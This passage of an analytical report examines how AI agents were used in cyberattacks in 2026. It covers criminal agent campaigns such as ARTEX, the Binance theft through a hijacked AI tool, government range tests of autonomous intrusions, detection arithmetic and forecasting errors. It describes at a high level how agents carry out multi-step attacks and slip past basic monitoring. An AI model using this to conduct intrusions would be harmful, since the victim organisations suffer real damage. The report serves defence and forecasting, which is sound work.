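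The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Check Point investigates attacks, so it will notice the first few criminals who use agents successfully. It also sells protection against the threat it describes. The Cambridge researchers study discussions among a large population of mostly small-time criminals, where a few successes would barely show. The most likely explanation is that a small number of capable criminals had begun using agents by mid-2026, while most had not.

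Axios reported some of those early uses that month. The security company Sygnia described a lone hacker who used AI to complete an attack in 72 hours that would normally have taken weeks. Conor Sherman of Sysdig said that attackers were now willing to go after targets they might once have left alone, as the break-even model predicts when attempts get cheaper. But hackers were mostly adding AI to the way they already worked, and fewer were trying to automate an attack from scratch. This is more gradual than adoption through the sale of a package that does the work of a whole gang.

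Check Point's research from November is the best evidence that one person can now run many attacks. The company examined criminals' setups of an agent tool called ARTEX, including the goals they gave it and each step the agents took (Mousicos, 2026, *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals*). In one campaign, the agents produced more than 400,000 messages across 292 targets, about 1,400 per target, and the attacker sent no instructions after the initial setup. Operators mostly checked on progress.

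In 2025, by comparison, a criminal using Claude Code attacked 17 organisations, according to ITPro. The numbers aren't equivalent, because the 292 were targets and the agents may have got into only some of them. The agents still made mistakes, and experts told Mousicos that ordinary good security was enough for now. Even so, a human team would need a long time to work seriously on 292 organisations, whereas here the operator's own labour placed almost no limit on the number of targets. If the agents succeeded against one target in fifty, the operator would have about six victims.

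Check Point also found that attackers often chose Chinese AI models, partly because they cost less. This is a small sign that criminals watch their expenses, as the economic models assume. Those who do will presumably run more attacks when AI prices drop.

### Crime figures

If criminals have adopted agents on a large scale, the number of victims should eventually reflect it, but the available totals are not yet enough to tell. According to figures that Sundriyal and colleagues cite, the FBI received over 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses of more than $893 million. Those losses average about $40,000 per complaint and equal roughly 5 percent of the $16.6 billion that Americans lost to all cyber-enabled crime in 2024.

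These losses are substantial, but they are weak evidence of how quickly criminals are adopting agents. Fraud with a cloned voice or an AI-written message counts as AI-enabled, even though it requires no agent or intrusion. Victims also can't always tell whether a scammer used AI, so some will miss it and others will wrongly blame AI for a well-written email. A single year's figure can't establish a trend, and the FBI's totals for 2026 won't be complete until the year is over.

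Counts of ransomware victims are also unreliable. They usually come from the websites where gangs name companies that haven't paid, so they miss many that paid quickly and include some that the gangs made up. Analysts estimate payments by tracing cryptocurrency to addresses that belong to known gangs. They keep identifying more of these addresses, so the totals for recent months start too low and rise later. A jump in the autumn of 2026 might not be clear until well into 2027.

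The number of victims could also grow faster than total payments. In the invented country with clustered values, the number of worthwhile targets rose from 1,000 to 9,000. If the first 1,000 were worth $2,000 each on average and the 8,000 new ones $750, attackers who went after all of them would make nine times as many attempts but collect only four times as much money. Counts of small victims would therefore be a better early warning than total payments.

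Even a clear jump in cybercrime would not prove that AI had caused it. A serious flaw in one widely used program can produce many victims in a month, and the arrest of a major gang can produce a lull. Stronger evidence would be a rise soon after a better model or scaffold became available, concentrated among small organisations that were previously not worth the trouble, with many intrusions running at once at a speed people can't match. Investigators have reported individual attacks with some of these features, such as the ARTEX campaign, but the present evidence doesn't show that agents have caused a rise in crime as a whole. In 2025 it was already unclear why criminals seemed to do less with AI than it could do.

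### The Binance theft

The largest theft of 2026 is a useful case for judging how much AI contributes to such crimes. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). A November Futurism report on Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

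The tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed AI. If Segal is right, the theft is an example of AI making a victim easier to rob. Companies that give AI tools access to important systems create new ways in that criminals can use without adopting agents of their own. Hughes and colleagues mention this as a likely early effect of AI on cybercrime, although they found little sign of it on the forums.

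The break-even model helps explain why the thieves relied on people. Suppose fifty people work on such a theft for a year at $100,000 each, at a total cost of $5 million. Even with a one in a hundred chance of success, the expected payoff would be $63 million. At that scale, saving on labour hardly matters, and the attackers will use whichever method is most likely to work. A state that protects its hackers also removes most of the risk of punishment. Cheap agents make the most difference in attacks on companies that would never have yielded enough money to justify a week of a skilled person's time.

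The theft will also distort the year's figures, because it is more than a third as large as all the losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI recorded for 2024. A comparison of the total value of cybercrime in 2025 and 2026 may well show a sudden jump in the year that agents learned to complete whole attacks, but much of that jump could come from one theft that people spent months preparing.

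## How defences interrupt an attack chain

Whether an attack is profitable depends partly on how often it succeeds, and defenders can lower that rate. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin designed the kill chain to help defenders stop an attack by breaking a single stage. An unreliable agent struggles to complete a long chain because its chances of success at each step multiply. The same effect helps defenders, since even a small chance of catching the intruder at each step adds up.

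### A small chance of detection at every step

Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but at each step the defender has a chance d of noticing and removing it. If these chances are independent, the agent finishes a 32-step attack with probability (1 − d)³². That is 72 percent if d is 1 percent, 38 percent if d is 3 percent, and 19 percent if d is 5 percent.

Real agents make mistakes and retry, and each retry gives the defender another chance to interrupt the attack. The last column of the table shows the agent from the earlier example, which succeeds 70 percent of the time and gets up to three tries at each step.

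| Chance of detection per try | Agent that never errs | Agent that needs retries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 42% |
| 1% | 72% | 27% |
| 3% | 38% | 11% |
| 5% | 19% | 5% |

When the second agent completes an attack, it has typically made about 43 tries instead of 32. It would almost never finish without retries, but they help much less when somebody is watching.

Stopping four attacks in five is a big improvement for a single company, but it matters less to an attacker with many targets. If every target had a 5 percent chance of catching an otherwise perfect agent at each step, the operator whom Check Point found running agents against 292 targets would still complete about 57 attacks. At $168 per run, the median on Zero Energy, each success would cost less than $900 even if failed runs cost as much as complete ones. Detection at this level wouldn't make the attacker's business unprofitable.

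### What stops an agent

Different defences act on different stages. Installing software updates, or patching, removes known flaws that an agent could use to get in or gain more rights. Access controls limit what the agent can do with a stolen password by requiring a second proof of identity or giving each account few rights. Separating a network into parts forces the agent to break in again to reach the machines that matter. Tested backups give the victim less reason to pay a ransom, though they don't interrupt the intrusion.

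Ordinary settings have already stopped at least one agent in a real attack. The Zhuhai hacker's agent never broke in because its targets' settings made both of the attacks it chose impossible. The owners may never have thought of these settings as a defence.

Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC found that the weaknesses attackers exploited with agents were not new. The NCSC thought good basic security could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Because these attackers had easy openings, this is weaker evidence about what the same agents would do if organisations closed them.

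Agents can also combine weaknesses that look minor individually. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes giving several models an ordinary researcher's access to a copy of the institute's own research platform. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in computing costs. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Blocking any one of the five steps would presumably have closed that route, as the kill chain predicts, but it is hard for a defender to know that the steps connect.

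How well network separation works depends on how it is configured. According to Zorz, a misconfigured router on Zero Energy let the agents reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. If specialists can make this mistake, it is probably common in ordinary companies.

### Noisy agents and late responses

An agent that tries everything produces a lot of activity. The NCSC said in November that the attack frameworks then in use were noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that this might change.

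How easily defenders can detect an agent depends on their monitoring. AISI's copy of its platform had the same detection systems as the real one, so the exercise was a useful test against working defences. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. A company with only the basic system might have missed even a noisy intruder.

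However, nobody was trying to remove the agent in this test or on Zero Energy, so neither test provides a realistic value for d. That would require a defender who notices the agent and removes it.

Defenders also have to remove the attacker in time. Suppose an attack takes 16 hours, with 32 evenly spaced steps, and the security team needs four hours to act on an alert. Alerts during the last eight steps come too late. If each step has a 3 percent chance of being detected, a perfect agent finishes 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent if the team could act immediately. If the whole attack takes three hours, the team is too late even if it detects the first step.

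Many intrusions leave defenders even less time. TechInformed reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to another, an interval called "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. Most of these criminals were presumably not using agents, so response was already too slow in many places before agents made the problem worse.

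Security that only slows an agent down therefore still helps, because an attack that lasts all day gives even a slow team a chance.

### From patch to attack

Patches fix flaws but also draw attention to them, because attackers can work backwards from an update to the flaw it repairs. The system that Google described in November did this automatically.

*Google: Vulnerability disclosures double* (Greig, 2026) gives an example of how little time defenders get. A research agent from Hacktron AI, working without human direction, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its public announcement, and five more groups within a week. The article gives no evidence that AI also helped the attackers.

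Suppose one company installs updates 30 days after their release and another installs them after five. If attacks begin on the fourth day, the first company is vulnerable for 26 days and the second for one. If AI lets attackers begin after one day, those periods become 29 days and four. The slower company is hardly worse off, but the faster one is vulnerable for four times as long. Faster exploits are therefore mainly a problem for organisations that patch fairly quickly. Those that patch slowly have more to fear from an increase in the number of attackers.

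Defenders also have far more patches to install. The Next Web reported that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft fixed a record 622 and credited AI with the increase. In the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, Ollie Whitehouse blames "technical debt", the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilience. AI is exposing that backlog faster than many organisations can clear it.

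### What the zero-day counts can show

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it, so no patch exists yet. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing* (Woollacott, 2026) reports an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month from January to August 2026.

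This increase is nearly 40 percent, although Woollacott calls it marginal. If the rate held for the rest of the year, the total would be about 132, well above the 2023 record. But the annual count had risen and fallen by more than ten between earlier years, so part of the rise could be ordinary variation.

Google's wider count, which also includes flaws that attackers began exploiting after disclosure, rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Without the zero-days, it rose from roughly three a month to roughly seven, so already disclosed flaws account for more than half of the increase. This fits Google's explanation that attackers were turning known flaws into working attacks more quickly, and that there had been no flood of zero-days.

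Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation. The evidence is stronger for discovery. Disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and software makers have said that AI found many of the flaws. There is no comparable information about whether attackers used AI to exploit a flaw. Google's researchers said only that it was "possible" that attackers found it easier to use AI on known flaws than to look for new ones.

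The rise could also have happened without attackers using AI. Twice as many disclosures give human attackers twice as many flaws to choose from, and better monitoring lets investigators notice more of the zero-days that attackers exploit. The count could also understate AI's effect, because an agent that breaks into a thousand companies through one flaw adds only one to it. Zero-day counts are therefore a poor measure of how many attacks agents carry out, especially since many known agent attacks relied on weak passwords or old flaws.

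Attacks appeared to lag behind the discovery of vulnerabilities for most of 2026. In July, The Next Web, citing the security company VulnCheck, reported that exploitation had not followed the surge in disclosures. Martin wrote in September that patches had come out at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, however, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with reports from organisations in several sectors. It attributed the rise largely to freely available attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

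That is the clearest official sign so far that use, not just ability, had begun to increase quickly. But the NCSC gave no numbers in the account Martin reports, and organisations may have reported more such attacks partly because the tools had become well known.

### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. In Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome security team describes using Gemini to discover, sort and repair flaws in the browser. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Google: We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June* (2026), two Chrome releases in June fixed 1,072 security flaws, slightly more than the previous 23 releases combined.

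Chrome is an unusually favourable case because Google writes the software, employs experts who can check the model's suggestions, and can send updates to users automatically. Most organisations depend on software they didn't write and can't repair.

AISI's exercise on its own platform gives a better idea of the work involved for everyone else. The project took two weeks and less than £1,000 in model costs, and every model found something worth fixing. Asking a model to read the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most warnings of serious flaws. Many of the reported flaws turned out to be harmless, and experienced engineers had to sort through them, so this method took the most human time. Letting an agent test the running system gave more conclusive results. Attackers get that kind of confirmation anyway when they try an attack.

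Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks this difference means AI favours attackers, at least for now. In September, Martin reported Chismon's argument that defensive work often has no clear sign of success for an automated system to aim at. A defender also acts on live systems, so a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that "all defensive problems are political problems". Somebody has to answer for the decision to change a live system, whereas an attacker can usually ignore a failed attempt.

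The argument is strongest for automatic responses, such as disconnecting a server that looks compromised. It is weaker for finding flaws, because engineers can test a suspected flaw on a copy of the system, as AISI did. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, lists both among three uses of AI: strengthening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. Automated flaw-finding will probably become routine well before companies let an agent shut down their email without supervision.

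Chismon advised organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat reports, and to judge further automation by criteria including an action's reach and whether it can be reversed. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system of agents meant to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon said that organisations could not yet rely on agent-run defence, so they should not delay conventional improvements while waiting for it.

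### The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy

AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, and the NCSC responded the same day with advice for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the advice. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those below the government's recommended security standards. However, it did not treat the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It expected such attacks to be detectable, but this helps only organisations that are looking for them and can respond.

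The NCSC set out three priorities:

1. Disconnect from the internet anything that doesn't need to be there, and put many of the remaining systems behind a login or a private network. Patch what is still exposed within hours rather than days, and watch it continuously.
2. Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. Until then, assume that an intruder may already have compromised them.
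3. Strengthen everything else with passkeys or a second login step, tested backups, rehearsed plans for responding to an attack, and the removal of unsupported software.

The NCSC admits that the measures are familiar, but the deadlines have changed, and so has the amount of risk an organisation can sensibly accept. It said that a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, so a company may need to reassess weaknesses it once judged too obscure to matter.

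Patching within hours will be hard for many organisations because it leaves little time to test updates, and Chismon's warning about patches that break live systems still applies. The first priority, reducing internet exposure, is more practical, because a system that isn't reachable from the internet usually doesn't need an emergency patch at two hours' notice. NCSC New Zealand gives similar advice, especially for old systems and those that control industrial equipment. It also tells organisations to assume that someone will eventually get in, so even those that patch quickly need monitoring and a response plan.

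### Who faces the change first

Good defences can delay when agents become dangerous to a particular organisation. Suppose an attacker wants an agent that completes at least half of its 32-step attacks, and agents' errors halve every seven months, as assumed earlier.

| Chance of detection per step | Reliability the agent needs at each step | Delay compared with no detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.86% | None |
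| 1% | 98.85% | About 6 months |
| 2% | 99.85% | About 27 months |
| 3% | Even a perfect agent falls short | Indefinite |

Raising the chance of detection from 1 to 2 percent per step gains an organisation far more time than raising it from zero to 1. The delay shrinks, however, if the attacker accepts a lower success rate. A 3 percent chance of detection per step would delay someone content to complete one attack in ten by only about five months. Large numbers of cheap attempts are therefore dangerous even to fairly well-run organisations.

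A country's average detection rate can also mislead. If every organisation had a 3 percent chance of detecting a perfect agent at each step, the agent would complete 38 percent of attacks. If half the organisations had a 6 percent chance and the other half had no chance, the average would be the same, but the agent would complete 57 percent of attacks, mostly against the unprotected half. In its forecast of cyber threats up to 2027, the NCSC expected a "digital divide" of this sort between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't.

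Small firms are likely to be at a disadvantage because few can pay someone to watch for alerts at night. Cheap agents could also make many of them worth attacking for the first time. A small firm that rents its email and file storage from a large provider is better protected, because the provider does the patching and much of the monitoring, although an intruder can still get in through a weak password.

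Hospitals and utilities often depend on expensive equipment that runs old software, and they can't easily switch it off to install an update. WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England in 2017 even though a fix was available. Replacing such equipment can take years, while AI models improve within months. In November 2026, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place.

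If organisations' defences varied smoothly, these differences would spread a rise in attacks over time, with the weakest defences falling first. But clinics or small manufacturers that share the same software and outside IT company could face a sudden jump together, while large banks notice little change. A security company that sells mainly to large businesses might miss the start of that jump.

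## Why forecasts of the transition have missed

Organisations that need years to replace old equipment have to rely on forecasts of when AI agents will become dangerous to them. Agents became capable of complete attacks sooner than most forecasters expected, but some forecasters expected a wave of AI-enabled crime well before there was any sign of one.

### How AISI estimates time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. AISI estimates horizons from its collection of single-skill tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of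 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

AISI measures progress by fitting a curve with a constant doubling time to the results of the most capable model at each date. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models that reason before answering appeared. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either rate implied. AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

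Two other groups found a similar pace. METR's results imply that horizons on software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which applied METR's method to hacking with the help of ten security professionals. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019, but 5.7 months since 2024. The agreement only partly supports these estimates, because groups that use similar methods on similar models can make the same mistakes.

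One weakness is that only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those six. A different set of long tasks might have suited the models better or worse. But errors in the human timings have a limited effect on a forecast. If experts need twice as long as AISI thinks, the true horizon is twice as long, which moves a predicted date by one doubling time. An error in the doubling time itself moves the date further with every doubling still to come.

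AISI tested whether its trend depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, and the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate described the past consistently, but two new models still broke the trend.

The token limit makes results comparable over the years, but it also lowers them. It probably makes progress look slower, because AISI finds that recent models gain the most from larger budgets. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 completed five of the six long tasks on every attempt, and it always completed the sixth once AISI lifted the limit.

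AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so if a model completes every task, the results would barely distinguish a 15-hour horizon from a 150-hour one. At 4.7 months per doubling, that difference is about 16 months of progress.

### From 16 minutes to 20 hours

AISI's figures imply a simple forecast. AISI estimates that The Last Ones takes an expert 20 hours, which is 75 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon. The horizon would have to double about 6.2 times (log₂ 75) to reach 20 hours. At 8 months per doubling, that would take 50 months from Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025, or until late 2029. At 4.7 months per doubling, it would take 29 months, or until early 2028.

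Mythos Preview completed the range in April 2026, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. Taken at face value, this would mean horizons doubled every five weeks.

But the forecast was for a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time on a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs and could use 100 million tokens. The table shows how the forecast changes if we assume that humans need less time for the task or that the model succeeds less often.

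| What the model has to achieve | Doublings needed | Months at 8 per doubling | Months at 4.7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-hour task, 80% success | 6.2 | 50 | 29 |
| 14-hour task, 80% success | 5.7 | 46 | 27 |
| 20-hour task, 30% success, constant hazard | 3.8 | 30 | 18 |
| 20-hour task, 30% success, METR's curve | 2.5 | 20 | 12 |

The second row uses Bowley's lower figure for the human time, which makes little difference. The success rate matters much more. Under Ord's constant-hazard-rate model, an agent that completes 80 percent of 16-minute tasks would complete 30 percent of 86-minute tasks. METR's curve falls more slowly as tasks get longer. If the 80 percent length is a fifth of the 50 percent length, which is within the range METR found, the same agent would complete 30 percent of tasks lasting about three and a half hours. These rows are rough because three successes in ten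 runs give only an imprecise estimate of the true rate.

Even the shortest forecast in the table is five months too long, and the larger token budget may explain the remaining error. Seven months at the faster pace allows about 1.5 doublings, but METR's curve requires 2.5. The forecast would have been right if using forty times as many tokens had doubled the horizon, or, assuming a constant hazard, multiplied it by five. Either effect seems plausible, so much of the error probably comes from comparing an occasional success on a large token budget with reliable success on a small one.

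Some of the forecast error came from faster progress. By mid-November 2026, less than 14 months after Sonnet 4.5's release, GPT-6.2 Astra could complete every run of Zero Energy, a network that AISI considers harder than The Last Ones. So reliable success also came in less than half the predicted 29 months. Without faster progress, the larger budget would have to lengthen the horizon about tenfold to explain this.

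A forecast that started from a newer model would also have missed. Lyptus estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about three hours at 50 percent success. If that horizon doubled every 5.7 months, it would take about 16 months to reach 20 hours, but Mythos Preview completed the range about two months later.

The success rate used in a forecast should depend on the attacker. Someone who can try hundreds of companies may be satisfied with one success in ten, so a forecast based on 80 percent reliability will be too late. A spy whose only target would notice a failed attempt needs much better odds. An attacker can also raise the token budget whenever the expected payment justifies it, whereas AISI keeps its limit fixed to compare models.

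### Dated forecasts

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, called "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" "unlikely to 2027" and said that people with hacking skills would still have to take part. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent, so the NCSC had not ruled such attacks out.

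Whether the forecast failed depends on what counts as development. If it means that an agent can complete every stage of an attack, the tests on Zero Energy come close to showing this, although the agents started inside the network and faced no human defenders. If it means that somebody has used an agent for a complete advanced attack, no public case clearly qualifies. "To 2027" is also ambiguous, because it might include 2027.

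The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If "unlikely" means 30 percent, the NCSC's forecast scores 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it didn't. A forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Because the NCSC never defined what would count as the event, its forecast could be either fairly good or worse than always saying 50 percent.

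Other judgements in the assessment have held up better. The NCSC expected AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks mainly by improving existing methods. In November 2026, according to Martin, it reported that attackers' agent tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker couldn't already get. In 2025 it had also expected skilled attackers to use automation to work at scale and to avoid detection. They have used it to work at scale, but the tools the NCSC saw in 2026 were still noisy. The NCSC also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which was correct but of little help in predicting dates.

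The agency has since become much more worried. The NCSC's newer assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency now considers it highly likely (about 80 to 90 percent) that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. It thinks it equally likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by then. These forecasts are easier to satisfy than the one from 2025, because people could still direct attacks that use AI-powered malware.

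In March 2026, a group of researchers estimated when agents might be able to attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human oversight. They assumed this would require a horizon of one working month, or 192 hours, at 50 percent success. Starting from GPT-5.2's horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on METR's software tasks and doubling it every seven months gave late 2028. Starting from AISI's cyber horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025 and doubling it every eight months gave spring 2030.

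Neither date has arrived, but the doubling times are already out of date. AISI's internal estimate in February, before this forecast appeared, was 4.7 months. Repeating the calculation with that figure and with METR's recent pace of 4.2 months gives dates from about late summer 2027 to spring 2028.

The researchers called their estimate naive and explained how it could be wrong in either direction. An intruder may get only one try at some steps, so a 50 percent success rate may not be enough. At an 80 percent success rate, GPT-5.2's horizon was only 55 minutes. But an agent with a low success rate can be dangerous sooner if it can easily retry and failures have no consequences. The researchers also noted that skills such as staying hidden for months might improve at a different pace from the skills in the tests. The timing of complete attacks would then depend on the skill that improves most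 slowly.

Most forecasts of AI progress in general have also been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters expected METR's 80 percent horizon for software tasks to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models reached it in April. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, which looked about right in October.

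Todd's review is good evidence of a general tendency, but it covers fewer separate mistakes than it seems to, because a single unexpectedly good generation of models can beat forecasts about mathematics, programming and company revenue at the same time. Todd also chose which forecasts to review, and none of those he scored was specifically about hacking.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in a survey of predictions for 2025 was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and fairly close on several other benchmarks. But it was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag hacking tasks. A miss on one benchmark in one year can't establish that hacking is especially hard to forecast.

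### Murray and the missing crime

In a 2025 essay in 3 Quarks Daily, Malcolm Murray asked where all the AI-enabled cybercrime was. A year earlier, he had run a Delphi study, in which experts typically make forecasts, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The cyber experts in the study had predicted large increases in cybercrime by the time he wrote the essay. FBI figures showed growing losses but no sudden AI-driven rise.

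Murray considered six explanations and rated how plausible each was:

| Explanation | Murray's rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies' safeguards keep criminals out | Low |
| Criminals are slow to adopt new technology | Low |
| Criminals are holding back until the best moment | Very low |
| Models do worse on messy real systems than in tests | Medium to high |
| Existing criminal businesses already pay well | High |
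| AI helps with only some stages of an attack | High |

The explanations Murray favoured fit the later evidence well. Agents failed more often on long tasks than on single ones, and Hughes and colleagues found that AI had done little for hacking as a business. But Murray was probably too quick to dismiss slow adoption as an explanation. He pointed out that ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, but opening a chatbot account takes a minute, while rebuilding a criminal business around agents takes far more work. He himself relied on slow adoption when he compared criminals to factory owners, who took decades to reorganise their factories around electricity.

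Some of his explanations could be expected to hold longer than others. AI companies can strengthen their safeguards, and a profitable business may keep its methods for years. But if the main obstacle was that AI helped with only some stages, it would disappear once agents could manage the rest. Murray suggested that AI might need to offer an end-to-end solution before people adopted it on a large scale. Within about a year of his essay, models were completing whole simulated intrusions. His argument was good, but it did not show that AI crime would always stay small.

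Murray's experts expected crime too early, and so did Flores, who predicted that cybercrime would become fully automated in 2026. Flores, however, worked for a security company that had a commercial interest in such predictions.

### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

Forecasters of AI's abilities often gave too much weight to earlier, slower progress. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and he also underestimated further acceleration. The choice of trend matters because shortening the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, as AISI did, brings the predicted date of a 20-hour horizon forward by about 20 months.

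Todd also misread percentages. A rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10 to 20 percent, because both are doublings. Progress toward completing a whole attack chain is even easier to miss, because the chance of completion can rise fortyfold while all ten runs in a test still fail.

Crime forecasts have the opposite problem, because people who know how capable the models are can easily forget what else a crime wave requires. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that agents will be able to complete attacks by a certain year. If they can, there is a 50 percent chance that criminals will have affordable access. If criminals have access, there is a 50 percent chance that agents will earn them more than existing methods, and if so, a 50 percent chance that the effect will be visible in crime figures by that year. The chance of a visible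 crime wave is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent, compared with the 80 percent a forecaster would give by considering only the agents' ability.

The same pattern has appeared outside crime. Todd and most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on national income or employment. But people did 5.7 percent of work tasks with AI help by the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4 percent. Slow effects on the economy therefore don't mean that few people use AI, and many cybercriminals could likewise be using it before total losses change much.

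The two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects agents to be able to complete attacks in 29 months and criminals to start using them at once, but agents reach that level in 7 months and criminals take another 22 to adopt them. The crime wave arrives on schedule, and the forecaster seems to have understood both processes. But if criminals need only three months to adopt the next improvement, the forecaster's next date will be wrong. One correct date is therefore weak evidence that the same method will work again.

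### How a change can start unseen

Laboratories improve their models between releases, but outsiders mostly see the released versions. If a company releases a model every seven months and its models' horizons double every 4.7 months, outsiders see horizons nearly triple on release day, even if progress inside the company was smooth. Just before the next release, the best public evidence is seven months old.

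Testers sometimes see models before release. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November and published its results on 1 December, a short delay for this field. But AISI kept its revised doubling time internal for months, so outside forecasters were still using the eight-month figure in March.

Attacks become public even later. A victim has to notice the intrusion, an investigator has to determine that an agent carried it out, and somebody has to publish the findings. In the cases investigated in 2026, this took from two weeks to three months.

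Delayed reports are more misleading when attacks are growing faster. Suppose a report shows ten attacks a month, but its data is three months old. If attacks double every year, there are now about 12 a month. If they double every month, there are now 80. A report with this delay is therefore good enough when growth is gradual but badly misleading during a sudden jump.

In early November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still had not seen exploitation increase along with the number of flaws. Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC said the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September, before Horne's warning.

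These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because AI-assisted attacks could rise while total exploitation stays level if attackers use agents for work they used to do by hand. But if the rise was as marked as the NCSC later said, it had begun up to two months before the public warning that described it as still to come.

Annual figures take even longer to show a change. The NCSC's 2026 review counts 80 nationally significant incidents, according to Constantin, but its data end on 31 August. An increase that began in September will not appear until the next review, which should come out around November 2027 if the NCSC keeps to the same timetable.

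An intelligence warning from June did better than many of the dated forecasts. The Five Eyes alliance, in which Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence, said AI would transform cyber operations and added: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The NCSC dated the start of its marked rise to about three months later. However, "transform" is vague enough to cover many outcomes.

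### Indicators that could give warning

No single measurement gives both early and reliable warning. Test results come earliest, but they are weak evidence of whether criminals will act on them. Crime figures measure harm directly, but only after it has happened. The notice periods below are rough, and most are based on one or two examples from 2026.

| Indicator | Likely notice |
|---|---|
| Agents complete more steps of a range, but never all of them | About two months before the first complete run |
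| A closed model completes a range that no model had completed | Four to seven months before an open-weight model does |
| An open-weight model completes a range | Weeks to months before criminals use it widely |
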